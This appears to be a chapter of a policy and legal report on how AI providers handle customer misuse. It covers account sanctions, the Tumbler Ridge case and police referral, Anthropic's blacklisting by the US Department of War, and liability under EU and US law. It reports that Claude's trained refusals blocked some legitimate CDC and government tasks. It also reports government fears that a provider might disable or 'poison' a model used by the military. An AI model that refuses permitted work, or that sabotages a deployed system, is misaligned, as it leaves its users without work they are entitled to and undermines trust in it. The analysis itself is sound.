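1. **Preserve the evidence.** On the first day, the provider stops automatic deletion and copies the account's logs, bills and correspondence. It does this before contacting the customer, who may otherwise destroy or move its own records. If the contract forbids storing requests, the provider keeps the volumes and classifier scores.
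2. **Hear the customer.** The provider identifies the condition it thinks the customer broke, shares whatever evidence it can without exposing a source, and asks for a reply within five working days. The customer may have an innocent explanation, such as a stolen password.
3. **Restrict.** If the evidence is credible and the possible harm serious, the provider blocks the suspect function or limits the volume while it investigates. It need not wait for the customer's reply, because it can quickly undo a restriction.
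4. **Suspend.** The provider disables the account if a restriction would not stop the harm, the customer evades it, or the customer refuses a check. It reviews the suspension every two weeks so that a temporary measure does not become permanent by neglect.
5. **Terminate.** The provider ends the contract after confirming a serious or repeated breach, or if the customer will not accept the checks needed to restore trust. It also closes linked accounts and warns any cloud partner that could sell the customer the same model.
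6. **Notify victims or authorities.** The provider warns people who can still protect themselves, as WhatsApp warned the users whom Paragon's spyware had targeted. It contacts the police about a danger to life. If the police are the suspects, it goes to an independent regulator or court instead.
7. **Record the finding.** Within 30 days, the provider records a breach, no breach or insufficient evidence, and gives its reasons. It sends the result to the customer, the person who reported the problem and the staff who decide on new sales.

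The last step would have prevented much of what GAO criticised. "Insufficient evidence" is an acceptable result if the investigator records it, because the next investigator can then see that the customer has already had one unexplained incident.

In the invented case, the provider received the newspaper's evidence about the interior ministry in July and was still considering it when the police beat a second source in August. Under this procedure, it would have restricted the ministry's staff accounts within days but kept the automatic feed from the emergency exchange open. It would not have reported the ministry to the ministry's own police. It could have asked the newspaper to help warn the journalists whose calls the unit had tapped.

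### When a ban is not enough

Closing an account may not remove the danger its user poses. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada, killed two family members at home and six people at a school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

An automated system had flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the user had described gun violence over several days and that about a dozen employees discussed whether to contact the police. Management decided not to. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not found "credible and imminent planning", which its rules then required for a referral.

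The user also got around the ban by opening a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. The company has a system for recognising people who return after a ban, but it did not detect her.

Banning a user can end the provider's contribution to a wrong, and sometimes that is enough to stop the wrong itself. A spammer who depends on a model to write thousands of messages may have to stop without it. But someone planning a shooting does not need a chatbot, and a state may not need any particular one. ChatGPT refused to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister for the user linked to Chinese law enforcement, but later status reports suggested that the operation had gone ahead without it, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. If a ban would not end the danger, the provider has to consider whether anyone else could reduce it.

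OpenAI has since changed its rules. It consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases, and it can now refer a user who has not mentioned a target, a method or a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the June 2025 account if it found the account today. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of returning users. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a further stage of investigation for the most serious cases, but the company still requires an "imminent and credible risk" before it notifies the police.

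There are good reasons not to report every alarming conversation. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor, called reporting every suspicion "just not workable" in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). OpenAI argued that unannounced police visits could distress young people, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a critical account of the case by the law firm Edelson. People may also stop discussing violent thoughts with anyone if they expect the police to come.

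To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a provider bans 2,000 users a year for violent content, and four of them will go on to attack someone. The provider could set its referral threshold at one of three levels.

| Rule for referral | Users referred | Future attackers among them | Harmless users referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named target, method and time | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| Expert judgement that the risk is serious | 200 | 3 | 197 |
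| Every ban for violent content | 2,000 | 4 | 1,996 |

Moving from the first rule to the second adds 178 harmless people and two attackers, or 89 harmless people for each attacker. That may be acceptable if an attack could kill several people and the police respond with a conversation and a check for guns. Moving to the third rule adds 1,799 harmless people to find one more attacker. That is much harder to justify, and the police might not be able to investigate so many cases properly.

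OpenAI used to refer only 15 to 30 cases a year, according to *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, Inshorts' summary of another Wall Street Journal report. That number doesn't show whether the threshold was too high, since nobody has published how many similar accounts the company banned and what their users did next. Nobody knows whether the police could have prevented this attack, either. But a rule that requires signs of imminent planning can miss a dangerous user who never mentions a plan to the chatbot. In this case OpenAI could see the conversations, while the police were better able to find out whether the user had weapons.

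The police are unlikely to ask for such information first. OpenAI received only 10 emergency requests for user data from authorities in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. The authorities generally have no reason to ask about an account they have never heard of, so the provider has to contact them first.

Canada has not settled what the law should require. A bill introduced in June 2026 would make companies report their criteria and processes for notifying the police (JURIST, *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots*, 2026). British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, wanted a duty to report violent content, but the bill does not include one (Fraser Valley Today, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). The province sued OpenAI in California in September, alleging that the company's reviewers recommended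 telling the police and that its leaders refused. No court has tested these allegations, and OpenAI has refused to give the province the shooter's conversations (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026), so outsiders cannot judge how clear the warning was.

### Wrongful cut-offs and dependent users

A provider that acts quickly will sometimes punish an innocent customer. Suppose misuse would cost outsiders 450,000 a week, while suspending an innocent customer would cost it and its users 50,000 a week. If *p* is the chance that the customer is misusing the model, suspension does more good than harm when:

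*p* × 450,000 > (1 − *p*) × 50,000

This is true when *p* is above 10%. If a guilty customer could move half its misuse to another vendor, the threshold would rise to about 18%. A narrow restriction needs much less evidence. If it cost an innocent customer 5,000 a week and stopped 80% of the misuse, it would be worthwhile when *p* is above about 1.4%. The provider can therefore restrict an account on early evidence but should wait for a fuller investigation before terminating it.

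The formula counts harm to users only when the customer is innocent, but people may depend on a guilty customer too. Callers to the interior ministry's emergency line need translation whether or not an intelligence unit is tapping phones. Counting their loss in both cases raises the threshold for full suspension only from 10% to about 11%, so their loss is a much better reason to keep the emergency service running separately, or to give the ministry time to replace it, than to leave the whole account open.

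Over time, frequent or unexplained cut-offs may also lead customers who fear losing their service, such as hospitals or foreign governments, to choose open weights instead. Fortune (2026) reported that a US government order cut users abroad off from two Anthropic models in June 2026. Those users could not have prevented the cut-off by obeying the usage policy. Providers that want to keep customers on hosted models therefore have a practical reason to make their sanctions predictable.

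Someone who did not make the original decision should decide the appeal, and do so quickly, because a customer that loses its service for six months may go out of business before it wins. During the appeal, the provider should let the customer export its own data and keep using any separate service that nobody suspects is being misused. If the provider acted on reasonable evidence that turned out to be wrong, it should restore the account and correct its records, including any warning it sent to partners. If it ignored evidence that would have cleared the customer, it should also pay for the losses the cut-off caused.

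## Supplying a government that refuses limits on use

Microsoft, Cellebrite and Paragon each cut off a foreign government, but Anthropic's dispute was with its own. The US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to permit two uses, and in early 2026 the government banned the company from federal work. Two federal courts have since reached opposite conclusions about whether the government acted lawfully.

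### What the military's terms allowed

Judge Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through other companies' platforms. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

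Military users had a looser usage policy than ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. But it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". That phrase is as open to argument as "mass", because someone has to decide how much a human must do before a weapon stops being autonomous.

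These limits were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It also could not directly see how the Department used Claude. Once a model was running on the Department's systems, the company could not access it, change it or shut it down. A monitoring tool in Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the tool could not block anything. A new version could reach the military only after cloud companies and the Department had tested it.

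Anthropic was therefore in much the same position as an arms exporter that has already delivered its weapons. If an officer had used Claude to search millions of Americans' messages, the company might never have found out. Its ban could work only if the Department's staff chose to obey it or someone revealed a breach.

Claude's trained refusals, however, can stop a task in a way a contract clause cannot. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to solve the problem. Judge Lin saw no evidence that the CDC thought the company had acted maliciously or negligently.

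### From negotiation to blacklisting

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Department platform. The Department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the Department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

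Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft clauses with Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department, from December to March. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

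Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said many other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

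Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, and the government acted quickly:

1. On the afternoon of 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Department and some other agencies six months to phase it out.
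2. About an hour later, Hegseth directed the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.
3. On 3 March, Hegseth made the designation formal. He did so under two separate statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. Within days, the Department told its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

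The government's written justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations, and complained that the company had become increasingly hostile in the press. Yet on 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said he thought they were "very close". Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

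### Why the district court ruled for Anthropic

Judge Lin's case covered the president's order, Hegseth's order and the designation under Section 3252, a 2011 law. That law lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. Lin temporarily blocked all three measures in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

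Judge Lin read Section 3252 as dealing with covert acts such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. The government produced no evidence that the company could interfere with a running model, and by the summer its lawyers had stopped relying on that claim. They argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Judge Lin answered that many of the Department's technology suppliers could attempt the same, and that the Department decides when to install a new version. Anthropic differed from those suppliers only in that it had asked questions and explained its refusal in public.

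She also found that officials had skipped steps the law requires. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his letters to congressional committees did not discuss such measures. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while still negotiating with Anthropic.

She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. The evidence included Hegseth's public accusations of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". She ruled that the Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the government blacklisted it. A chance to respond would have helped, because Michael's main fear rested on a misunderstanding of the technology that the company could easily have corrected.

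Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Judge Lin also said the Department did not have to buy Claude and could choose any vendor.

### Why the appeals court ruled for the government

The other case, which concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Notice & Comment, a legal blog, describes the Act as rarely used. In April, the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing how the Department obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

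On 25 September the court upheld Claude's exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, reports that they found "ample support" for the Department's conclusion. In their view, keeping Claude in the Department's information systems posed a national security risk of the kind the Act covers, whether the Department or a contractor had put it there.

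*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the judges' reasons in more detail. The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing military operation overseas. On free speech, the judges concluded that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a term the Department considered essential, not because the company supports AI regulation. They found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion. In their view, the president and the secretary were the ones to decide how to balance the risks.

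Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the Clearinghouse, she disagreed over the Act's definition of a supply chain risk, which she presumably thought Anthropic did not meet. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that she had accused the Department of overreach at the hearing in May, while Katsas and Rao focused on how unpredictable AI models are.

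### Why the rulings differ

The wording of the statutes partly explains this. Section 3252 requires a risk from an "adversary", while the 2018 Act covers a risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product, which makes it easier to exclude a supplier that means no harm. Anthropic objects that the majority's reading gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a technology industry group that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

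But the statutes do not explain why the two courts also disagreed about free speech and fair notice. The courts were reviewing different measures. Judge Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and an order to military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. Under that order, a company that makes army boots could not have used Claude for its accounts. The appeals court reviewed only Claude's exclusion from the Department's supply chain, which is easier to defend as a decision about what to buy.

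The judges also gave Claude's refusals different weight. Judge Lin saw the CDC's difficulties as a problem with the commercial model, and one Anthropic had helped to solve. The majority thought the blocked tasks showed that the company's restrictions could get in the way of government work. Lawfare reports that the government also worried about undisclosed guardrails in the model. This is its best technical argument, because testers can check how a model responds to the prompts they think of, but they cannot rule out a refusal in a situation nobody tried. But the same is true of every other company's model, and the government conceded before Judge Lin that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

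On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive. Unless it reverses this ruling too, the Department can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 Act, even though Judge Lin rejected the wider measures.

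### Refusing a sale, setting conditions and punishing a supplier

The dispute over Anthropic's conduct is clearer when divided into three questions: whether a supplier may refuse to sell, whether it may sell on conditions, and whether the customer may punish it for either. Public commentators often treated the conduct as a single act of defiance.

Hardly anyone denies that a company may refuse to sell. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business (Thayer 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). The main legal exception would be compulsion under the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use but did not. A company that declines a new contract leaves the military time to find another supplier, but withdrawing a tool during an operation could endanger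 soldiers. Anthropic offered an orderly handover and could not have switched Claude off anyway.

A supplier may also propose conditions, and the customer may reject them. The Department had accepted the two bans for about two years, and an elected government does not surrender its authority by signing a contract it could have declined. This would be different if only one company could supply what the military needed, because its conditions would then amount to national policy. But Hegseth said he had many other vendors, which makes it hard to argue that Anthropic was the only possible supplier.

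Making a government ask for exceptions during an operation is more intrusive than a fixed ban, because officers know about a fixed ban beforehand and can use another tool. Michael told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but the Department had good reason to object, because a commander who has to phone a company during an attack depends on whoever answers. Exceptions are safer if both sides agree on them in writing before an emergency.

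The government also cited a remark by an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. There was no evidence that the company tried to stop that use, and Amodei told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to it. A supplier can question a use without blocking it, but a customer in the middle of a war may reasonably want to know whether the supplier will go on to refuse.

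On punishment, the answer depends on how far the government goes.

| Government's response | Who bears the cost | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Buy from another company | Anthropic | Lawful, as Judge Lin accepted |
| Exclude Claude from the Department's systems, including contractors' work on them | Anthropic, and contractors that use Claude for that work | Unlawful under Section 3252 (Judge Lin), lawful under the 2018 Act (appeals court) |
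| Stop every federal agency from using Claude | Anthropic and civilian agencies | Unlawful retaliation (Judge Lin) |
| Bar military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Anthropic, and contractors' unrelated work | Unlawful; the government conceded that no statute allows it |
| Compel Anthropic to supply Claude without limits | Anthropic | Threatened but not attempted |

The first response is an ordinary customer's choice. Lawfare points out that the government does not need extraordinary powers to stop using a vendor. The Department argued in reply that cancelling its own contracts would not deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. The concern is reasonable because a contractor could build Claude into a targeting system without the Department buying it directly. But Michael's memo did not mention it, and the Department never explained why the ordinary rules on subcontractors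 were inadequate.

The wider measures had much less to do with any military risk. One of the agencies that stopped using Claude regulates housing finance, so it has no combat operations that a model could interrupt. Just Security makes a similar distinction, arguing that courts would have strong reasons to defer to a judgment that Claude is unsuitable for sensitive military work, but not to a punishment for public advocacy.

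Punishing one supplier also affects what others are willing to say. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions, and the company estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Another vendor that finds its model is unreliable at identifying targets now has a reason to keep quiet, and the Department would then lose warnings it needs, however it responds to them. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 people who work on AI warned that the measures discouraged professional debate about the technology's risks.

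### Elected officials and the people who make the model

The best case for the government is that people accountable to the public should decide on the use of force. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can investigate the Department or cut its budget, but nobody elected Amodei. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Thayer argues more practically that a vendor's control over lawful military uses makes it uncertain whether an essential tool will be available.

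These arguments apply to good and bad limits alike. A company whose limits protect civil liberties today could have new owners in five years who forbid the military to use its model to defend an ally they dislike. If several vendors each had their own list of forbidden uses, an operation that combined their models would have to comply with every list, even though voters had chosen none of the restrictions.

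Anthropic's strongest argument for limiting a government's use of its model is that it knows what the model cannot do safely. An aircraft maker can warn an air force that a wing will fail above a certain speed without vetoing a military decision. The president's authority to wage war does not make a model better at distinguishing soldiers from civilians. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare is largely a technical limit of this kind, so it should be possible to say what test results would justify lifting it. A company that would keep the ban whatever the results is making a moral judgment. It may be entitled to do that, but it cannot then justify the ban by its technical knowledge.

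The surveillance ban depends more on political judgment. Amodei's warning that Claude might collect too much was technical, but his argument that the law had fallen behind was about what the law should be. Engineers have no special authority on that question, and a legislature has a better claim to decide it. However, people may decline to help with a lawful act. Under the theories of complicity discussed earlier, they are responsible for the help they knowingly give, and a government cannot remove that responsibility by making the act lawful. The ban also covered only Anthropic's own product, so the Department could still carry out lawful surveillance with other tools.

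According to Fox News, the Pentagon denied wanting to use Claude for either purpose. If that was true, the two bans would have had little practical effect on it, and the dispute was mainly about the principle. Both sides could then have gained from a compromise, which may be why Michael thought a deal was close.

The argument from democratic accountability also depends on oversight, because voters can hold officials responsible for a surveillance programme only if someone outside it can find out what they did. Anthropic could not see how the Department used Claude, so its limits could not replace oversight by an inspector general or a congressional committee with access to the records. A government that asks suppliers to trust its elected leaders has a stronger case if it gives these bodies that access.

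### What "all lawful uses" leaves open

Hegseth's January order applied to every contract for AI services, so it covered OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic. Within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, OpenAI announced the deal mentioned earlier, which allows "all lawful purposes" with some limits. OpenAI and the Department reportedly also agreed on a technical "safety layer". Amodei called this "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, but he was criticising a rival that had just gained from Anthropic's exclusion, so his opinion is weak evidence of how well the layer works. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

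Law, contract and technical controls restrain a military user in different ways. The table shows what each would be left to cover under different terms when a customer runs a model for secret work.

| Terms of supply | What decides whether a use is allowed | Who could discover a forbidden use | What could stop it at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any lawful use, with no other limits | The law, as the government's lawyers interpret it | Official inspectors, courts and whistleblowers | The military's own chain of command |
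| Lawful use with contractual bans, as Anthropic proposed | The law and the wording of the bans | The same people, since the provider cannot see the use | The chain of command |
| Lawful use with a technical layer, as OpenAI reportedly agreed | The law, any limits in the contract and the layer's settings | The same people, and anyone who can read the layer's logs | The layer, if it recognises the request and the user cannot switch it off |

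A clause that allows any lawful use changes in scope whenever the law changes. If Congress relaxed a surveillance statute, the provider would have agreed in advance to uses that were illegal when it signed. The government also usually decides first what is lawful, and a court may never review that decision if the programme is secret. The redrafted contract for the interior ministry avoided this problem because its ban did not depend on what the law allowed.

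Technology can also make an old law more permissive in practice. Suppose an agency may lawfully hold billions of location records, purchase histories and social media posts. When analysts had to read them one by one, they could study only a few people closely. A model could combine them into a profile of every adult in the country without the agency collecting anything new. A provider that relies only on the law to limit use has agreed to this profiling unless a statute forbids it.

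A provider that accepts a lawful-use clause can narrow it. For example, the contract could define "lawful" by the statutes in force at signing and require a new agreement if those statutes change. It could also require the Department to give an inspector general the logs and legal opinion for each sensitive use. Neither term would give the provider any role in an operation.

Technical controls offer the strongest protection, but they also give the Department the most reason to fear a veto. A filter that blocks surveillance of Americans could wrongly block a search for a kidnapped soldier. The contractual bans that Hegseth rejected could not interrupt anything, so by this measure they were among the least intrusive limits a provider could set. The trained refusals that worried the appeals court were a separate problem, because Claude might still have refused some requests even if Anthropic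 had dropped both bans.

### Arms exporters and a company's own government

An arms-exporting state can refuse a licence or suspend deliveries if it has doubts about a foreign buyer, as Sweden did with Venezuela. The buyer can protest or buy elsewhere, but it has no legal power over the exporting government. Israel's defence ministry was in largely the same position when Microsoft withdrew services from one of its units.

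Anthropic's customer was also its government. The Department grants the clearance that a company needs for secret work, and it awards contracts to many of the firms that buy Claude. The president can direct every other federal agency, and the law gives him some power to compel production. Arms export controls do not protect a company in this position, because they rely on its government to restrain a foreign buyer, and here the only government that could have done so was the buyer itself.

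An exporting state also has a mandate that a company lacks. British ministers answered to Parliament when they suspended export licences for Israel, whereas Anthropic's managers answered to its board and investors. This difference supports the government's view that a company should not set military policy, but it does not show that limits on an elected government's use of a weapon are improper in themselves.

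The United States routinely restricts how other democracies may use the weapons it sells them. The US Army has also accepted conditions as a buyer, when it promised Romania that it would not re-export the rockets later found with Islamic State. That promise was less intrusive than Anthropic's bans, because it limited who could receive the rockets and not how American soldiers fought, but nobody thought it gave Romania command of American forces.

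The main democratic objection to Anthropic's bans is therefore that a company wrote them. Congress could answer it by debating the two uses and either openly permitting them or banning them by statute. The statute would apply to every vendor, so the Department could not avoid the ban by switching to a supplier with fewer conditions, and no company could drop it to win a contract.

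## Assigning legal liability after harm

EU law imposes duties on AI providers and deployers, so a regulator can fine a company for breaching them without proving that it helped anyone commit a wrong. Victims usually need to bring a separate claim to get compensation. In the United States, victims mostly have to rely on older rules about defective products, negligence and helping wrongdoers.

### Duties under the AI Act

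Most of the AI Act's duties concern high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its provider intends it for a sensitive use in one of eight listed areas, including recruitment, policing and migration. Articles 9 to 15 set the main requirements for the provider's system, and Article 26 sets the deployer's duties.

| Task | Provider | Deployer |
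|---|---|---|
| Purpose | States the intended purpose and writes instructions | Follows the instructions |
| Risk | Assesses risks before sale, including from reasonably foreseeable misuse | Monitors the system and suspends use if it becomes dangerous |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Assigns competent, trained staff |
| Records | Builds in automatic logging | Keeps the logs for at least six months |
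| Serious incidents | Reports them to the authorities | Tells the provider first, then the authorities |

A deployer that ignores the provider's instructions for a high-risk system can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The provider's written limits therefore have legal force that an ordinary usage policy lacks.

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose a bank buys a general chatbot to draft letters and then uses it to rank job applicants. The bank becomes the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. The original provider must give the bank the information and technical access it needs to comply, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out turning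 its system into a high-risk one. A clear ban can therefore leave much of the legal burden with a customer that ignores it.

For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements into a checklist for hiring software. A firm that builds such software on another company's model is responsible for the finished system but may be unable to get the technical information it needs to show that the system complies.

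The rules are less clear about when a firm that further trains a general-purpose model becomes a provider. Teichmann cites scholars who consider this one of the Act's most significant grey areas. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. But someone can remove a model's safeguards with far less computing power.

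*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that the Act contains little about deliberate misuse, while the voluntary code of practice for providers of general-purpose models contains much more extensive measures against it. The Act does require providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and it bans a few uses outright, such as building face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet.

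The Act might hardly affect the interior ministry in the invented case, even if the ministry were in the EU. A tool that ranks emergency calls by urgency is high-risk, but one that only transcribes and translates them probably is not. If the ministry used the model to profile suspects in an investigation, it would probably become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. The ministry might argue that the Act does not apply because its intelligence unit was protecting national security. The Act excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them, but it still covers systems that also have a civilian use.

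The outright bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. But according to Gardhouse and colleagues, amendments that the EU's Council approved in June 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A deployer therefore cannot yet breach Article 26 in December 2026.

### Whether a working model can be defective

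The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable, so an injured person must prove that a defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Software counts as a product, even if customers only use it over the internet. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

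Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Blycha, Myint and colleagues note in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after sale. The directive's preamble extends foreseeable use to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration, but this would not easily cover tapping journalists' phones.

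A misused model could still be defective if it lacked a safeguard that people were entitled to expect. If a public chatbot gave someone clear instructions for making a nerve agent, a victim could argue that it should have refused. A victim could also argue that a safeguard was missing if poor security let a thief take over a customer's account. A court would probably find no defect in the speech model, because people expect it to transcribe accurately and it would transcribe an emergency call in the same way.

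The directive also limits recovery to certain losses, which include death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data files, but not loss of privacy alone. The source whom the police beat would have a covered injury if he could prove a defect, but a journalist whose calls the unit only transcribed would not.

If the product is defective, the deployer's wrongdoing does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. The manufacturer may try to recover some of the money from the deployer afterwards.

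### Four American cases against suppliers

When a product works as intended, the victim may instead rely on secondary liability, which is legal responsibility for helping someone else commit a wrong. The US Supreme Court has ruled for the suppliers in four such cases since 2023.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. A federal statute allows suits against anyone who aids an act of terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies knew the group was using their platforms to recruit and raise money. The US Supreme Court held that liability requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong. It unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated the group like any other user and had no particular connection to the attack.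 Under the ruling, the weaker the connection between the help and the attack, the more evidence a victim needs that the supplier meant to help.

*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) concerned guns that traffickers bought from American dealers for Mexican drug cartels. A 2005 federal law shields gun makers and dealers from most suits over crimes others commit with their products. One exception covers companies that knowingly break a law on selling or marketing guns, and Mexico argued that the makers had done this by aiding the dealers' illegal sales. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Mexico had alleged that the makers knew some dealers were breaking the law and did too little about it, but had not shown that they actively helped with particular illegal sales.

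In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), where the facts against the supplier were stronger, the Court had upheld the conviction of a mail-order drug company that sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed and encouraged his large orders with discounts. The speech model's provider would look more like that company if its sales staff had responded to the tenfold rise in audio by offering the ministry a bulk discount.

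In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), the Supreme Court overturned a finding that an internet provider was contributorily liable for its subscribers' music piracy. A jury had awarded the record companies about $1 billion after Cox kept serving customers despite repeated notices about them. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* quotes the Court's test, under which a provider is liable only if it intended customers to use its service for infringement. The copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it.

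According to Faegre Drinker (2026), the Supreme Court held that "mere knowledge" of infringement was not enough for liability, and that a service is tailored to infringement only if it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. A general-purpose AI model would almost never meet that description. The ruling concerns copyright, but Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* suggests that it could affect generative AI services.

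*Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) is the closest of the four to the interior ministry case. According to Partners in Justice (2026), members of the Falun Gong spiritual movement alleged that Cisco had customised its surveillance technology to help China track them. They said Cisco knew the Chinese authorities would use it for torture and other violence. The US Supreme Court did not decide whether these allegations would be enough for liability. The majority held that courts may not create new claims for violations of international law under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789. It also held that victims cannot sue accomplices under the Torture Victim Protection Act, because that law covers only someone who "subjects" another person to torture.

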